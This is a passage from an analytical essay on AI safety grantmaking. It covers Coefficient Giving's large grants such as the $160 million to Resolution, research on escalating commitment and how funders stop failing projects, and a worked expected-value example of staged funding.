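The other reason is that Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropy and wants organisations to be big enough to use it well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

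Grantees who expand now are relying on two forecasts, one about AI and one about future donors. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years. It will need more funding in the fourth year to keep paying the larger staff. If new donors don't appear, Coefficient Giving will have to fund the larger field alone or let it shrink. What remained of the nuclear aeroplane project similarly depended on a second forecast, which also failed.

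The two forecasts are also linked. Stan argues that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on Claude's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also heavily exposed to AI.

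Another of his commenters suggested that this may be fine, because safety funding is worth much less if AI has stalled. That is true of work aimed at 2028. But a stall would make it more likely that advanced AI arrives late, and projects aimed at 2040 would lose their income just as they became the most useful part of the portfolio. A donor could hedge by selling some AI shares now and setting the proceeds aside for longer-term work.

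### Which grants would be hardest to stop?

Resolution is a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that aims to speed up rigorous alignment research, partly by having AI do some of the reasoning. Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. In 2025 the funder's technical safety programme spent $157 million on more than 200 grants, so a mistake on an average grant would have cost about $800,000.

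According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Those conditions stop money from piling up unused, but they don't depend on whether the research works, so Resolution could meet them and receive the full sum while its approach was failing.

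Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only initial funder. One of several funders can leave a grantee without much damage, but if Coefficient Giving left, Resolution would probably have to close or shrink drastically. As at Shoreham, stopping would do real harm. Resolution plans to raise money from other sources later, which would reduce that harm.

Coefficient Giving now does more to found organisations itself and encourages existing grantees to ask for bigger budgets. Berger makes a good case that such grants can do the most good over time. But the grantmaker helps shape these projects, and in experiments people put more money into options they had chosen themselves. The approval process also makes it harder to end a mistaken grant. When one investigator knows a grant well and one other person has approved it, the person best informed to decide whether to end it is the one who recommended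 it.

Funders can withdraw much more easily from smaller grants with an end date. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work offered grants that were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The funder can stop by not renewing the grant, and the grantee knows from the start when the money will run out.

Stopping a mistaken project frees both money and researchers. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so the money might go unspent for a while. Freeing the researchers is more valuable, because they could move to something better.

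### What helps people stop?

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six techniques for making people less committed to a losing project. Pala, Vriens and Vennix describe all six in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

| What the decision-makers did or heard | Money they put in after bad news |
|---|---|
| Wrote out the pros and cons of each option | No clear reduction |
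| Set minimum targets, with a change of policy if the project missed them | Less |
| Heard something that eased their worry about justifying themselves | Less |
| Heard that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No clear reduction |
| Heard that others would judge how well they made the decision | Less |
| Heard that others would judge how their first investment turned out | More |

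A later study didn't reproduce the effect in the last two rows, which suggest that funders should judge grantmakers on their reasoning instead of their results. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original procedure as closely as they could and didn't find the effect. They then tried again with stronger instructions, and the database lists the replication as failed.

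Targets set in advance have better support. Pala and colleagues report a 1997 study of failing new products, in which Boulding and colleagues found that fixing a stopping rule beforehand worked well, as did giving the later decision to someone else. Giving managers better information didn't help, because they bent it to fit what they already wanted. In Pala and colleagues' own experiment, information helped somewhat. Business students who had backed a failing supermarket strategy could invest up to €1 million more. Those given no help invested about €624,000 on average, while those given a diagram of causes and effects invested about €433,000. A plain list of important factors worked nearly as well as the diagram, but both groups still invested a great deal in the failing strategy.

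Pala and colleagues point out that a fixed rule discourages people from working out why a project is in trouble. A safety project might miss its target because the idea is wrong or because two key people left in the same month, and the rule treats both cases the same way.

### Should someone else decide?

After the nuclear aeroplane, it seems natural to have one person start a grant and another review it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this on 123 employees of an engineering firm. The employees imagined that the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 of it when the customer began to favour a competitor. They could save the other $40,000 or spend it for a 20 per cent chance of getting the $100,000 back, a gamble that loses $20,000 on average. Half learned that they had approved the budget themselves,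 and half that a predecessor had.

Of those who had approved it, 30 out of 60 carried on, about the same share as the newcomers (26 out of 58). Feedback on the approvers' judgement mattered more. Of those told they had used good judgement, 21 of 31 carried on, compared with 9 of 29 told they had judged badly. This seems to contradict Simonson and Staw, who found that making failure less threatening helps people stop. Perhaps people who are told their judgement is good trust it on the next bet too. It is probably safer to reassure grantmakers about their careers than about the grant.

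Evidence from real banks is more favourable to new decision-makers. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that changes of senior executives predicted write-offs of bad loans. Write-offs didn't predict changes of executives, so the pattern wasn't just banks sacking people after bad years. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and new decision-makers reduced further commitment to failing loans, but some lenders resisted downgrading their borrowers' risk ratings, perhaps to avoid the scrutiny that a downgrade would bring. A grantmaker who expects to lose a grant as soon as it is rated poorly has the same reason to rate it generously.

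Handing the decision to someone else isn't a sure remedy either. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) argue in *Vicarious Entrapment* that a second person can escalate a commitment because of the first person's sunk costs. This is a particular worry in AI safety, where many possible reviewers have worked with the people they would review.

A reviewer also has to learn the subject, and Dunegan and colleagues warn that replacing managers disrupts continuity. Because grantmakers are so scarce, time spent reviewing old grants delays new ones. It makes sense to review the few largest grants this way and let the small ones expire. GAO's findings on temporary panels are a reason to use the same outside reviewers for each review and always ask them whether to stop funding.

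### A staged grant, worked through

Suppose a project costs $60 million and has a 30 per cent chance of producing a success worth $150 million. Funding it all at once loses $15 million on average, because the expected return is only $45 million.

Now suppose the first $15 million pays for a stage that ends in a test. The test passes 90 per cent of projects that would succeed and 20 per cent of those that would fail. The funder pays the other $45 million only to projects that pass.

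Out of 100 such projects, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The test lets through 27 good ones and 14 bad ones, 41 in all. In millions of dollars, the average result per project is:

```
at once:   0.30 × 150 − 60               = −15.0
staged:    0.27 × 150 − 15 − 0.41 × 45   =  +7.05
```

The funder gains about $7 million on a project that wasn't worth funding all at once. A project that passes has a 66 per cent chance of success, compared with about 5 per cent for one that fails.

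The gain depends on stopping when a project fails its test. Continuing would cost another $45 million for a 5 per cent chance of $150 million, an average loss of about $37 million. A funder who always continued despite a failed test would again lose an average of $15 million per project.

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Average result per project |
|---|---|
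| None | +$7.1 million |
| The funder continues after one failed test in three | −$0.3 million |
| Only half of the good projects pass | −$5.6 million |
| 60 per cent of the bad projects pass | −$5.6 million |
| The funder pays $5 million to wind up each project that fails | +$4.1 million |
| The pause for the test cuts the value of a success to $130 million | +$1.7 million |

The second row is the main risk for a funder that likes its grantees. Continuing to fund a third of the projects that fail their test eliminates the whole benefit of staging, even if it seems humane. A test that is too easy to pass does even more harm, so the grantee and the grantmaker shouldn't write it by themselves.

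Sometimes a funder should continue a project even after it fails a test. If the project initially had an 80 per cent chance of success, it would still have a 33 per cent chance after failing, and continuing would cost another $45 million for an expected value of $50 million. Since the test couldn't change the decision, the funder would do better to skip the pause and commit the full sum at the start. This is the best argument for Coefficient Giving's practice of betting big from the start on teams it strongly believes in. The argument holds only if that belief is well founded, and in this example the funder would need to be at least 77 per cent sure at the outset that the project will succeed.

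### Lost staff and slow work

Staging is hard on the people doing the work. In the example, 59 projects in 100 end after the first stage, and researchers who expect this will look for other jobs before the test. Berger notes that some of the people his organisation tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and strong safety researchers have similar options. A grantee that passes may still lose its best staff during the pause.

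Paying to wind down stopped projects is a cheap solution. At $5 million per project, it preserves more than half the gain. Staff who know they will get several months' pay have less reason to leave early or exaggerate weak results. Stopping a project is also less frightening for the grantmaker, because it won't put people out of work overnight.

A more serious problem with early tests is that they can end good projects that start slowly. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, under its old name, gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running on the side. Coefficient Giving says the first full cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme is now MATS, which trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A test based on the first year's numbers could easily have ended it. Berger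 chose the example because it worked, so it can't show how many slow starters turn out well. In the staged example, rejecting good projects makes the scheme lose money once fewer than about 68 per cent of them pass.

MATS also suggests a way around the problem, which is to save strict tests for the move from a small budget to a large one. A first grant of $250,000 is small enough that a funder can renew it a few times without much evidence. By the time a large increase is considered, the funder has a record to judge, and much more money is at stake.

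Resolution skipped the small step, but its own plan includes something like a test, because it intends to seek larger sums from other funders once it has shown success with partly automated alignment research. It could agree with Coefficient Giving now, while neither has much to defend, on what would count as success, by when, and which outsider would judge it. Some of the $52 million could then depend on the outsider's verdict. The judge would have to allow for Resolution's other aim, which is to find evidence of why alignment is hard. A clear negative result would meet that aim and also be a good reason to move the money.
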